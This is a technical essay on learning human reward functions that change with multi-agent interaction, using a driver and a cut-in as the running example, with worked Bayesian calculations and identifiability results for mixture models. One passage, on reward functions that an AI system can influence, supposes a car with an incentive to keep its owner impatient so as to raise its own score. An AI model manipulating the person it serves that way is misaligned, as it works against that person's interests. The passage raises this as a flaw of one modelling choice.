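# Learning reward functions that change with multi-agent interaction

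## Learning what a person wants from their choices

In robotics, a reward function is a formula that scores possible behaviour by how well it suits the person the robot serves. A self-driving car can use one to compare braking with holding its speed and do whichever scores higher. Few people could write a formula that covers every traffic situation, so researchers usually have a program learn it from what a person does or chooses. Most researchers assume that each person has one formula that never changes. A smaller number study formulas that change in response to how nearby people or machines have just behaved.

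Suppose a driver is on a busy road when another car forces its way into the gap ahead. The driver brakes and lets it in. A little later another car tries the same thing, and this time the driver closes the gap. In 2019, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues used a hypothetical case much like this one to introduce their problem in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*. They suggest that the sudden braking frustrated the driver, who then cared less about cooperating and more about not losing ground. Now suppose this driver buys a car that should drive as its owner wishes. The car's software has two recordings of the same person making opposite choices in nearly the same situation, and it must decide what to do at the next cut-in.

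### Scoring a few seconds of driving

Basu and colleagues write H for the agent that should match the person's preferences, which in the driving example is the person's own car, and E for the other agents around it. The state of the road at time t, xₜ, holds the positions and velocities of all of them. The next state depends on the present one and on what everybody does:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, actions of H, actions of E)

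A trajectory ξ is the record of these states and actions over a few seconds. It includes E's actions as well as H's, so braking for a car that has just swerved in is a different trajectory from braking on an empty road, even if H slows down in exactly the same way.

A trajectory contains far more detail than is needed to judge it, so a designer chooses a few numbers that seem to matter, called features and written φ(ξ). The 2019 study used five, which cover lane centres, road edges, speed, alignment with the road and distance to other cars. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's researchers, gives formulas for four of them in a closely related driving simulation.

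| Feature | What the program averages over the trajectory |
|---|---|
| Lane centre | exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre |
| Speed | (v − 1)², where v is H's speed and 1 is the target speed |
| Alignment with the road | cos θ, where θ is the angle between H's heading and the road |
| Distance to other cars | exp(−7a² − 3b²), where a and b are the sideways and lengthways distances to the other car |
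| Road edge | a penalty for closeness to the edge (the thesis has no formula for it) |

The exponentials make a feature shrink with distance. A car straight ahead adds about 0.05 to the fourth row at a distance of one unit and about 0.47 at half that distance, so this feature measures closeness.

The reward function is a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w₅φ₅(ξ)

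The features are given, so the program only has to learn the weights w, which differ from person to person. For example, a cautious driver has a large negative weight on closeness, and a driver who hates to depart from the target speed has a large negative weight on the speed feature.

The sum is linear in the features, but it can still represent a preference for a middling speed over very low and very high ones, because the speed feature is a squared difference. This requires someone to have thought of the right feature beforehand. Bıyık had people teach a robot a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. A linear reward always put the best shot near the corners of the area that the robot could reach, regardless of what the person thought of the targets in between. After the same 15 questions, a more flexible kind of reward function predicted people's answers significantly better. Linear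 rewards are still used largely because they have few unknown parameters, and the learning method that the thesis uses becomes impractical as that number grows. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, studies only linear rewards.

### Learning from demonstrations

One way to find w is to watch the person drive. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of someone doing a task well and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good choice. (Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, deriving behaviour from a reward function.) The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the advantage with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot's program only copies an expert's turns, it has no turn to copy at a junction the expert never visited,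 but if it infers that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere.

The trouble is that recordings alone do not pin the reward down. If the expert's behaviour is the best available, then the true weights must give it at least as high an expected score as any other behaviour. But weights of zero pass that test too, since under them everything scores the same, and so does any positive multiple of the true weights. Gammelli and colleagues describe several remedies. The one that matters most here is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the most random distribution over trajectories whose average features still match the expert's. Where chance plays no part in how the state changes, that distribution has a simple form:

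P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over every trajectory the person could have driven, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A trajectory that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, so the program treats the person as someone who tends to choose high-scoring trajectories but not always the highest-scoring one. The program picks the w that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

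Watching people still has drawbacks. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, pointed out that many people find it hard to demonstrate what they want or express it as a number. Demonstrating can be hard, for instance, with a many-jointed robot arm or in an aggressive driving manoeuvre. What people do may also differ from what they want done for them. Bıyık's thesis cites earlier work, also led by Basu, which suggests that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

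Recordings also cover only the traffic that was present when they were made. Bıyık (2021) gives the example of a car that has learned from its owner's driving and then meets an aggressive driver unlike anyone in the recordings. The car causes an accident by sticking to what the owner did. This resembles the cut-in problem, but here the owner's wishes may never have changed, and the car fails because the recordings did not convey them.

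### Learning from comparisons

In preference-based learning, the program shows a person two short videos, and the person picks the one they prefer. This is easier than demonstrating good driving or assigning scores.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the program needs a model of how the answer depends on w. The usual one is this:

P(A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

This formula comes from Luce's choice axiom, a standard model of human decisions in cognitive science. It is also the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from, which makes it much easier to compute because the sum over everything the person might have done has only two terms. The probabilities depend only on the difference between R(A) and R(B). When the difference is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory, and as it grows, they choose the one with the higher reward nearly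 every time. Bıyık multiplies the rewards by a "rationality coefficient", which is low for someone who answers erratically. Basu and colleagues leave it out, so in their version the size of the weights alone determines how consistently the person chooses the higher reward.

This example returns to the cut-in, with invented numbers and only two of the features. In option A, H brakes to 0.6 of the target speed and lets the other car in. The speed feature is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and closeness averages 0.10. In option B, H stays at the target speed and closes the gap, so the speed feature is 0 but closeness is 0.45.

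A patient person might have a weight of −4 on closeness and −5 on the speed feature. That gives R(A) = −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2 and R(B) = −1.8, and the choice rule gives

P(A) = exp(−1.2) / (exp(−1.2) + exp(−1.8)) ≈ 0.65

A hurried person with weights of −2 and −10 has R(A) = −1.8 and R(B) = −0.9, and chooses A with probability about 0.29. Both people might choose either option, but the patient one is more likely to give way.

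The program does not know which kind of person it is dealing with. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each candidate w, and revises it after every answer by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | question, w) × old belief in w

Suppose the patient and the hurried weights are the only candidates, and the program starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The person picks A. The program multiplies each belief by the probability of that answer under those weights, which gives 0.5 × 0.65 for patient and 0.5 × 0.29 for hurried. Rescaling the results to sum to one gives 0.69 for patient and 0.31 for hurried. Real programs do the same over a continuum of weights, which they represent with a set of samples. For demonstrations, the probability of the recorded trajectory replaces the probability of the answer.

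An answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information, so the person may have to watch a lot of videos. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that good demonstrations are hard to get, and that learning from comparisons means recovering a complicated function from yes-or-no feedback. One solution is to use both. In Bıyık's version, the program forms a rough first belief from demonstrations, then refines it with comparisons. People who tried it rated the resulting robot as better at its task than one that had learned by inverse reinforcement learning alone, though the study found no evidence that they thought the method was easier to use.

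Comparisons can also be made without a person watching videos. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test on recordings of real robots, where each comparison pairs a successful attempt with a failed one and the successful attempt is labeled as preferred. This is convenient for teaching a robot to grasp things. It would not help a system learn what the driver wants, because the driver can drive successfully whether they let the other car in or keep it out.

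### What "static" assumes

In their standard form, both methods assume a static reward function, in which w stays the same whatever the other agents do. Basu and colleagues cite eight earlier self-driving car papers in which H follows one reward function throughout, whether nearby cars swerve aggressively through traffic or let others merge.

H's behavior can still vary with E's under a static reward, because the features depend on the movements of both. A car with fixed weights can brake for a near vehicle and ignore a distant one, or give way to one car and not to another if the gaps or speeds differ. But being cut off cannot change how much the driver minds braking or being close to another car.

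In the Bayesian calculation the assumption takes the form of a product:

belief after n answers ∝ starting belief × P(answer 1 | question 1, w) × … × P(answer n | question n, w)

Every factor contains the same w, and none depends on what the person saw or chose in an earlier question, so the order of the answers cannot affect the final belief. In the driver example, suppose the later cut-in has exactly the same features as the earlier one. After the driver chose to give way, the belief was 0.69 patient and 0.31 hurried. The choice to close the gap moves it to 0.53 and 0.47, almost back to where it began. The program would have ended with the same numbers if the driver had closed the gap first and then given way. It therefore cannot distinguish a person who gives way until provoked from one who calms down after one outburst.

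Demonstrations are harder to use when the reward can change. Bıyık extends the same Bayesian treatment of demonstrations to every method in the relevant chapter of the thesis except the one for changing rewards, because it is then ambiguous what process produced a demonstration. For example, a driver may lose patience partway through a single recording.

Basu and colleagues proposed learning several sets of weights for each person and a rule for how recent events move the person from one set to another. They called this combination "reward dynamics" and learned it using hierarchical queries, which are chains of comparison questions where each new scene continues from the option the person just chose.

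## When a preference changes and when it only seems to

A driver who gives way to one car and blocks the next may want something different the second time, or may want the same thing but now expect other cars to behave worse. A car that learns from its owner has to distinguish these cases because it should change its reward weights only if the preference has changed. If only the expectation has changed, it should keep the old weights and revise its forecast of the traffic.

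### The argument for changing rewards

Basu and colleagues argue from cases like the cut-in that a static reward function cannot match what people want. Written out step by step, the argument is:

1. In the same physical scene, with the same options, a person chooses differently after other agents have behaved differently.
2. A static reward function that scores only the current scene makes the same prediction both times.
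3. So no such reward function fits the person.

The second step follows from the choice rule only for probabilities, not for individual choices. The patient driver from the earlier example gives way with probability 0.65, so over two identical cut-ins that driver will give way once and refuse once nearly half the time. One pair of opposite choices is therefore very weak evidence against a static reward.

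So the first step has to be comparing how often the driver gives way in different situations. Suppose the driver gives way 65% of the time on an ordinary day but only 29% of the time just after another car has forced its way in. A static reward has to assign one probability to both situations, so it will be wrong about at least one. A researcher who does not record what happened before each cut-in will miss this pattern. As Basu and colleagues point out, when each question is treated separately, the change looks like noise in the person's answers.

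It is also hard to be sure that two scenes are the same. Five features leave out most of what happens on a road, so the second car may have approached faster, or the driver's exit may have been closer. If a missing detail like this explains the difference, the designer needs a better list of features. Basu and colleagues assume in their argument that the designer already has the right list.

### A fixed reward with a longer memory

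Even if the argument succeeds, it only rules out fixed rewards that look at the current scene. A fixed reward could also take the past into account. Let n be 1 if another car has forced its way in during the last minute, and 0 otherwise. Then consider

R(ξ, n) = (−4 + 2n) × closeness + (−5 − 5n) × speed feature

The four numbers in this formula never change. When n is 0, the formula gives the patient driver's weights, and when n is 1, it gives the hurried driver's. n has to multiply the features, because if it were a separate term in the sum, it would add the same amount to both options and cancel out. Any rule by which past events determine a person's weights can be written like this, if necessary with separate weights for every possible history. So a fixed reward over the whole history can fit any such behaviour.

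Economists have had the same dispute about tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, both understood very broadly. For example, people listen to more good music the more of it they have heard. Stigler and Becker attribute this to a skill built up by listening, which they call consumption capital, rather than to an acquired taste, the usual explanation. The person's desire for appreciation stays the same, but its price falls because an hour of music now yields more of it. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the euphoria that a given amount produces, so someone whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price will use more heroin and get less euphoria from it. In both examples, a stock left behind by past events plays the role of n in the formula.

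Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and propose judging it by how useful its explanations are. That seems the right standard for reward dynamics too. The three replies to the objection differ in strength.

One reply is that a designer would have to know in advance which parts of the history matter. This has some force, but it applies to reward dynamics as well. The formula above works because its designer already knew that forced merges count and that their effect lasts a minute. For a real driver, tailgating or a horn might count too. Learning separate weights for every history is impractical, since ten earlier encounters, each either polite or rude, already make 1,024 histories. As for reward dynamics, the switching rule in the model of Basu and colleagues uses the same features as the reward, so an event that those features miss cannot change the person's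 mode.

A better reply is that a hidden mode summarises the history compactly. With two modes, the program has to learn two sets of weights and a rule for moving between them. Once it knows the current mode, it can ignore the rest of the past. The rule can also involve chance, which a reward based on history alone cannot easily accommodate, since the same rude merge might infuriate a driver on Monday and leave them calm on Tuesday. A fixed reward could cover that only by taking the driver's mood as an input, which would make it equivalent to a list of reward functions, one for each mood. Nobody could tell the two descriptions apart by observing the driver's choices. The objection is therefore right that choices can't prove people lack a fixed reward, but that is no reason to avoid a model with modes.

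The third reply concerns what the robot should do with the reward it has learned. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study decision problems in which an AI system can change the reward function of the person it serves. They prove that once someone has decided how to score a whole course of events, including the changes in the person, some ordinary problem with a fixed reward has the same best policies. The proof puts the full history into the state and gives the whole score as a reward at the last step, with no reward before then. However, the larger state does not help with the hard part, which is deciding on the score.

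Including the driver's mood in the state suggests that the car should judge each moment by the driver's mood at that moment, but the driver might disagree. When calm, they might want the car to keep giving way even when they are furious, and a reward that depends only on the current mood can't represent that preference. The driver's answers also don't determine how to compare scores between moods. Adding 10 to every score in the impatient mode would leave the probability of every choice unchanged, because each choice depends on the difference between two scores in the same mode. But a car that tries to maximize its total score over a trip would then have a reason to keep its owner impatient.

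### What counts as a change

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available learning method would infer about how the person evaluates things at that time. Under this definition, anything the method cannot separate out becomes part of the reward, including hunger, mood and false beliefs. They find it somewhat strange to call a changed belief a changed reward, and debatable whether someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten has changed their preferences.

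Their notation suggests a narrower test, which is whether the person evaluates the same course of events differently at two times. The person could compare the same pair of videos twice, once when calm and once after a bad ten minutes in traffic. Each video has to show everything relevant, including what happened beforehand and how it ended. If the person prefers a different video the second time, something about the person has changed.

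Behaviour can change for at least four other reasons while the result of this test stays the same. The person may have a new belief about the other agent, still be learning the task, have switched strategies for reaching the same goal, or be in a context where a particular feature matters more.

### Suspicion that the other driver is drunk

Suppose the car ahead starts to weave and the driver behind drops back. The driver seems to have developed a new dislike of being close to other cars, but may have disliked it just as much before and only changed their prediction of what the car ahead will do.

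A driver with a weight of −4 on closeness who expects the gap to stay at one unit scores that gap at about −0.2. The driver then suspects that the other driver is drunk, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the gap will suddenly halve. With the closeness values given earlier for these two distances, the expected closeness is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.47 ≈ 0.18, and the score falls to about −0.7. A program that ignores the suspicion would need a weight of about −14 to explain the same behaviour. It would then keep its owner far away from every car, including those with sober drivers.

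We can separate the accounts by asking the driver to rank finished recordings, which show whether the car ahead swerves and so leave nothing to forecast. If the driver ranks them as before, the caution came from a belief. If they now rank the ones with smaller gaps lower, their preference has changed. Each recording should show how the encounter ended, or the viewer will still be guessing. In real traffic, an explanation can also separate the accounts. A driver who learns that the other car was avoiding potholes no longer has a reason to hang back, unless they have come to dislike closeness itself.

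Philosophers of economics make a similar distinction. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) compares three models. In the first, only a person's information changes. In the second, their prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, their desires can also change. The first model is enough to explain the driver behind the weaving car, because only the driver's information changes.

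### A novice getting used to a robot

On the first day with a robot arm, a person may want it to move slowly and stay well away. A month later, they may want it to move fast and work close by. Perhaps they have come to like working near the robot, or perhaps they have learned that it stops when it should.

It would help to let some newcomers watch the robot for a few hours before they express any preference. If they skip the cautious phase, the early caution came from unfamiliarity. It would also help to check whether the change lasts, because learning about a robot that always behaves the same way should settle down, whereas a mood can come and go. But neither observation can show whether the person discovered a liking for close work that they always had or formed a new one, because both would lead to the same choices.

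*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) uses simulations to study what a program can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning. The simulated learner estimates how good each action is and revises that estimate after every attempt. The program runs a copy of the learner for each candidate reward function, checks which copies would have behaved as the observed learner did, and updates its belief about the reward function by Bayes' rule.

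A learner can reveal more about their preferences than an expert can. In the smallest example, one action produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are swapped. If they are swapped half the time, the choice of action makes no difference. An expert knows this and picks at random, which reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who doesn't know this repeats an action that has just produced the fruit they like and switches after getting the other one.

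But the program must correctly assume that it is observing a learner. Giles and Chan tested this on a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate reward functions, giving the true one an initial probability of 4%. When the program wrongly assumed that a learner had a settled way of acting, that probability was barely above 4% after 181 attempts. The opposite mistake was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less harm. For one learner in the middle of the range, the probability still reached at least 20% under most of the wrong rules tested. Giles and Chan think these results justify letting people practise before an experiment starts recording them. Their tests involved no people, so it remains unclear how well such simple learning rules describe a person getting used to a robot.

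Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that what an observer can provably learn about a person's preferences depends on how the person learns. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall compared with the best possible behaviour shrinks to zero over time. The observer can find out what such a person likes best. In the simplest setting, where nothing changes between choices except what the person has learned, the observer only has to keep guessing that the person's latest choice is the best one.

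The observer cannot find out how much the person likes anything else. In the proof, a person always chooses the same option. They may value only that option or value all the options equally, and their behaviour would be the same either way. No method can rule out a large error in this case, however long the observation lasts. This would be a serious gap for the car. A driver who always lets others merge shows that they prefer to do so, but the car also needs an estimate of how strong that preference is, since its strength determines how much delay would make the driver stop letting others in.

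The guarantees are better for a learner who follows the noisy choice rule and whose reward estimates approach the true rewards. This learner sometimes takes the worse option, and how often they do so shows how much worse they think it is. If a driver gives way 65% of the time, the difference in reward is ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.6, assuming a rationality coefficient of 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who applies this calculation to all the choices so far can bound the total error. If the learner learns at a certain typical rate, the total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so the average error per choice shrinks towards zero.

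This result requires the observer to know the rationality coefficient and to have seen the person take every action at least once. The bound is also loose for actions the person rarely takes. More importantly for the cut-in driver, all the guarantees assume that the true reward stays the same while the person learns about it. They do not cover a driver whose reward changes with mood, and pooling all of that driver's past choices would mix the different moods together.

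### Tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 points and the other gets nothing. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Such a player becomes hostile after bad treatment and friendly again after good treatment. This looks a lot like switching between two modes, but it can also be a sensible way to collect points while wanting the same thing in every round. A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 6 points and then 0, instead of 4 and 4, so retaliation teaches the partner that defecting lowers their total. Some research on human-robot interaction is about robots that adapt to such changes in a partner's behaviour. Basu and colleagues distinguish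 this from their own aim of learning how the reward itself changes.

The natural test is to watch what players do when they know they won't meet again, since there is then no point in teaching anybody a lesson. The retaliation also has to leave the player worse off, which makes the prisoner's dilemma a poor game for this test, because a selfish player would defect in the last round anyway. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A selfish player would accept a penny, but in experiments that Rabin (1993) reviews in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, people reject unfair offers even when they play only once. The equivalent for the driver would be to close the gap against a stranger even if it meant, perhaps, missing their own exit.

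### Reciprocity as a fixed preference

Costly retaliation rules out pure strategy, but it still does not show that a preference has changed. Rabin's own model explains it with a fixed preference about how people treat each other. He starts by defining how kind another player is to you:

kindness = (what you get − your equitable payoff) / (the most you could have got − the least you could have got)

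All of these amounts take your own choice as given and consider what the other player could have done. The equitable payoff is halfway between your best and worst payoffs, counting only outcomes where neither of you could have gained without the other losing. Your utility is then

U = your own payoff + their kindness to you × (1 + your kindness to them)

The other player's kindness is positive if they are kind and negative if they are unkind, and you gain by treating them the same way.

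In the prisoner's dilemma above, kindness comes out at 0.5 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. The model is sensitive to the size of the stakes, so suppose that each point is worth 0.1. Against a player who cooperates, cooperating has a utility of 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.15. The other combinations work out like this:

| What you expect the other player to do | Your utility if you cooperate | Your utility if you defect |
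|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Defect | −0.75 | −0.15 |

A player's best choice changes with the other player's conduct, while the formula for U stays the same. If each point were worth more than 0.25, defecting would be the best choice even against a cooperator. Rabin thinks it is realistic that higher stakes can outweigh fairness. He expects most people to reject a 90–10 split of one dollar, and the vast majority to accept one million dollars out of ten million.

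Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* explains similar behaviour by supposing that some people care about equity. This preference can also stay fixed while the behaviour it produces varies with the situation.

The reward in Rabin's formula depends on more than physical events. If the other player is forced to cooperate, their kindness is zero and you defect, even though their action is the same as before. Similarly, a driver whose lane is ending has to merge and one who is jumping the queue does not, but their cars might move identically, so a feature list made from positions and velocities would miss the difference. Rabin also gives an example in which a player's best reply to the same move depends on what they think the other player expected them to do, and shows that payoffs attached to the moves alone cannot reproduce this. He mentions work by Van Kolpin,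 who argues that conventional game theory can handle such cases if the players' beliefs count as part of their strategies, which is much like putting the mood into the state.

Unlike a grudge against one driver, a mood can affect how someone treats third parties. In Rabin's model, a player responds to how a particular opponent treats them. In the cut-in story, the car that the driver shuts out is not the one that forced its way in earlier, but it tries the same manoeuvre. A driver who repays each car for its own conduct should therefore treat both the same. To explain the difference, the theory would have to include resentment towards drivers in general, which requires a memory of earlier encounters. A cleaner test would use a car that signals politely and waits. If the driver also refuses to let that car in shortly after someone else's rude merge, a change of mood is the more natural explanation.

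### Impatience behind a slow driver

In another everyday example from Basu and colleagues, someone stuck behind a slow driver gets impatient and makes drastic manoeuvres, giving more weight to efficiency and less to avoiding collisions than they usually would. But perhaps this person has a train to catch. Their desire to catch it hasn't changed, but every minute behind the slow car makes it more important to drive fast.

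*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) presents a learning method built around this kind of explanation. Its main example is a robot arm working near a stove. The arm can pass right over the stove when it is off, but should keep its distance when it is hot. The person values safety over efficiency to the same degree in both cases, and the heat only affects how much distance matters for safety.

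The method replaces each feature with a "calibrated" one, which a small neural network computes from the original feature and the rest of the state:

R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + …

Here s is the state, φ′ is a calibrated feature, and the weights θ stay fixed. When the stove is off, the calibrated distance from it should be the same everywhere, so it doesn't affect the robot's choice. The values should differ greatly between near and far if the stove is hot. To learn the calibrated feature, the program shows a person two states and asks which one respects that feature better, or whether both respect it equally. It asks separately about overall preferences to find the weights.

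Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The competing methods had to learn the effects of context from ordinary preference questions. After an initial round of training questions for all the methods, the new one needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the others to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten preference questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. The improvement was smaller when all three features depended on context. The simulated people in these tests had rewards built from calibrated features, which gave the method an advantage that real people might not.

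Twelve real people then taught the program how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from a stove. They rated the calibrated versions as closer to their wishes than the original features, even after 25 questions. Six of them wanted roughly the same thing for the distance from a person, and the other six described five different variations. In the simulations, the method had trouble recognising that a feature had become irrelevant, for example when the stove was off.

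These results show that it can be useful to keep the preference fixed and let the context vary, but they are not evidence that preferences really are fixed, because the method assumes it. The contexts were also easy to handle because the program's description of the state already included the heat and sharpness of objects, though nobody told it which properties mattered. Driving is harder because the car's description of the road does not include whether a driver is impatient.

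For the slow driver, the two explanations predict different behaviour when the time pressure is equal. Suppose the driver makes two trips, with the same number of minutes left to catch the train and the same traffic ahead. On one trip they left home late and have had a clear road so far, while on the other they left early and lost the time behind a slow car. If only the time pressure matters, they should drive the same way on both. If they take more risks after the slow car, then being held up has changed something other than the time pressure.

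Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, use similar mathematics for what they regard as real changes of preference. One of their examples is a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity, which they doubt he does solely because of anything he learned from the crash. In their model, every option has several dimensions, and only some of these motivate the person at a given time:

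u(x) = the sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over the dimensions j that currently motivate the person

The functions vⱼ give the value the person places on each position on a dimension. They never change, but the set of dimensions that count does. Similarly, a calibrated feature drops out when the stove is off, but in that case the outcomes themselves differ, because passing over a cold stove is a different event from passing over a hot one. The businessman ranks the same options differently after the crash, so his preference has changed by the test of evaluating the same events twice.

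The model uses five value functions to cover all 32 sets of motivating dimensions that five driving features could give. But each dimension either counts in full or does not count at all. The patient and hurried drivers both mind closeness, though to different degrees, and a model needs separate weights for each mode to represent that directly.

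## What a single reward function gets wrong

Suppose a driver has two modes, calm and impatient, and picks the video they prefer from a pair shown by a program that uses a static reward function to model the driver. As before, option A gives way at a cut-in and option B closes the gap. When the driver is calm, A's reward is 1.5 higher than B's, so by the choice rule they pick A with probability 0.82. When they are impatient, A's reward is 1.5 lower than B's and the probability is 0.18.

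### Averaging over two modes

If the driver spends half the time in each mode and answers questions at random moments, about half of the answers are A. The program therefore infers a reward difference of zero, meaning no preference, although the driver has a clear preference at every moment. A car with this reward would choose arbitrarily between the two manoeuvres and do the wrong one about half the time. Asking more questions would only make the estimate of zero more certain.

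The error is harder to spot when one mode is more common. If the driver is calm 80% of the time, the pooled rate of choosing A is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69. A static reward can match this rate with a difference of 0.80 in favour of A. But now suppose the program shows a pair of videos whose features differ twice as much, or four times as much, so that every reward difference grows in proportion:

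| Reward difference when calm / impatient | True rate of choosing A | Prediction of the static reward |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 / −1.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| +3 / −3 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| +6 / −6 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The true rate never exceeds 0.80 because the impatient driver almost never picks A in the widest pair, but the static prediction keeps rising towards 1.

Someone looking at the data would probably mistake this misfit for noise. The fitted difference of 0.80 is about half the calm driver's 1.5, and a permanently calm but rather careless person would produce the same result. In Bıyık's version of the choice rule, the program could explain the answers with a low rationality coefficient. If it fits the first two pairs together, it can also split the error between them and predict 0.66 and 0.79, each within about three percentage points of the truth. Even the gap between 0.83 and 0.77 exceeds two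 standard errors only after about 190 answers to the wider question, and people who teach robots usually answer far fewer questions than that.

A better fitting method does not recover the information lost by pooling the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers methods that choose a model by minimising its average loss over separate comparisons. Their result depends only on the average probability of each answer, so even with unlimited data they generally cannot estimate how much the reward difference varies between respondents. The same algebra applies when one driver answers in different moods.

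### Fitting two reward functions

The obvious repair is to fit two sets of weights to the same comparisons. Let d be the difference between the features of A and those of B, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is the choice rule written in terms of the reward difference x. Then

P(A) = α σ(w₁·d) + (1 − α) σ(w₂·d)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two modes, and α is the share of answers the person gives in the first mode. This is a mixture model. Most research on it uses the same formula for groups of people with different tastes, where α is the share of people in the first group.

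The model is identifiable if unlimited data of this kind would determine w₁, w₂ and α exactly, apart from swapping the names of the two modes. This is worth checking before collecting any data, because if two different settings of these parameters produce the same probabilities for every possible question, no method can determine which one is right.

Comparisons can fail to reveal a person's preferences when those preferences vary. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a two-line proof. Suppose half the answers come from weights w and half from the exact opposite, −w. If w gives a probability σ(x) of choosing one option over another, −w gives σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so the average is 0.5 for every pair of options. The driver who is calm half the time fits this case if the two sets of weights are opposite on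 every feature. The program could not tell whether this driver has strong opposite preferences, weak opposite preferences or no preferences at all.

Unequal shares do not remove the problem. For the driver who is calm 80% of the time, the formula becomes

0.8 σ(x) + 0.2 (1 − σ(x)) = 0.6 σ(x) + 0.4 × 0.5

The right-hand side describes a second driver who is calm 60% of the time and answers by coin flip the other 40%. Whatever the program asked, this driver would answer separate comparisons with the same probabilities as the first. But a car should treat the two drivers differently, because the first sometimes wants the gap closed and the second never does.

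Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, show how a third option can break such ties. (A multinomial logit is the choice rule for any number of options.) Translated into driving, their construction involves three manoeuvres, which are braking early, braking late and closing the gap, and three drivers:

- The first driver scores both kinds of braking 1.5 above closing the gap when calm, and 1.5 below it when impatient.
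- The second scores early braking 1.5 above closing the gap and late braking 1.5 below it when calm, and the other way round when impatient.
- The third is indifferent between all three manoeuvres.

If the first two drivers spend equal time in each mode, all three drivers answer every pairwise question 50:50. When they choose from all three manoeuvres at once, the first driver closes the gap 40% of the time, the second 18% and the third 33%. The first driver chooses mainly between the two kinds of braking when calm but likes neither when impatient, and so often closes the gap. The second driver nearly always likes one kind of braking better than closing the gap.

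Chierichetti and colleagues prove that if the two components have equal shares, the exact choice probabilities for all pairs and triples of options determine both components. But for shares of two thirds and one third, they construct two different mixtures that give the same probabilities for every pair and triple and differ only when there are four options. Tang's *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) later showed that, for any shares, such failures occur only for a negligible set of parameter values.

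*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) gives a more general condition. In a Plackett-Luce model, a person builds a ranking by using the choice rule to pick a favourite, then a favourite among the remaining options, and so on. Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of k such models over m options is not identifiable if m ≤ 2k − 1, even when every answer ranks all the options. For two modes, three options are therefore too few, but four are enough. For three modes, five options are too few.

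The paper's cautionary example is an Irish election in which earlier researchers had found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates. Under the identifiability condition, a mixture of four components cannot be uniquely determined with fewer than eight candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore have fitted the votes equally well.

### When pairwise answers are enough

These worst-case results show that some parameter values cannot be recovered, but such values might be rare. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that they are rare for pairwise comparisons when there are two components and at least five items, each with its own score. The exact probabilities for all pairs then determine both sets of scores and the shares, except for a set of parameter values with measure zero.

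Counting equations and unknowns makes the five-item requirement plausible. Each pair of items gives one equation. Four items give six equations, but a two-component mixture over them has seven unknowns, which are three relative scores in each component and one mixing share. Five items give ten equations and nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to check one five-item example, proved that the result holds for almost all other five-item mixtures, and extended it to more items by induction. The theorem covers only two-component mixtures, and the equal mixtures from the driving example are among its exceptions.

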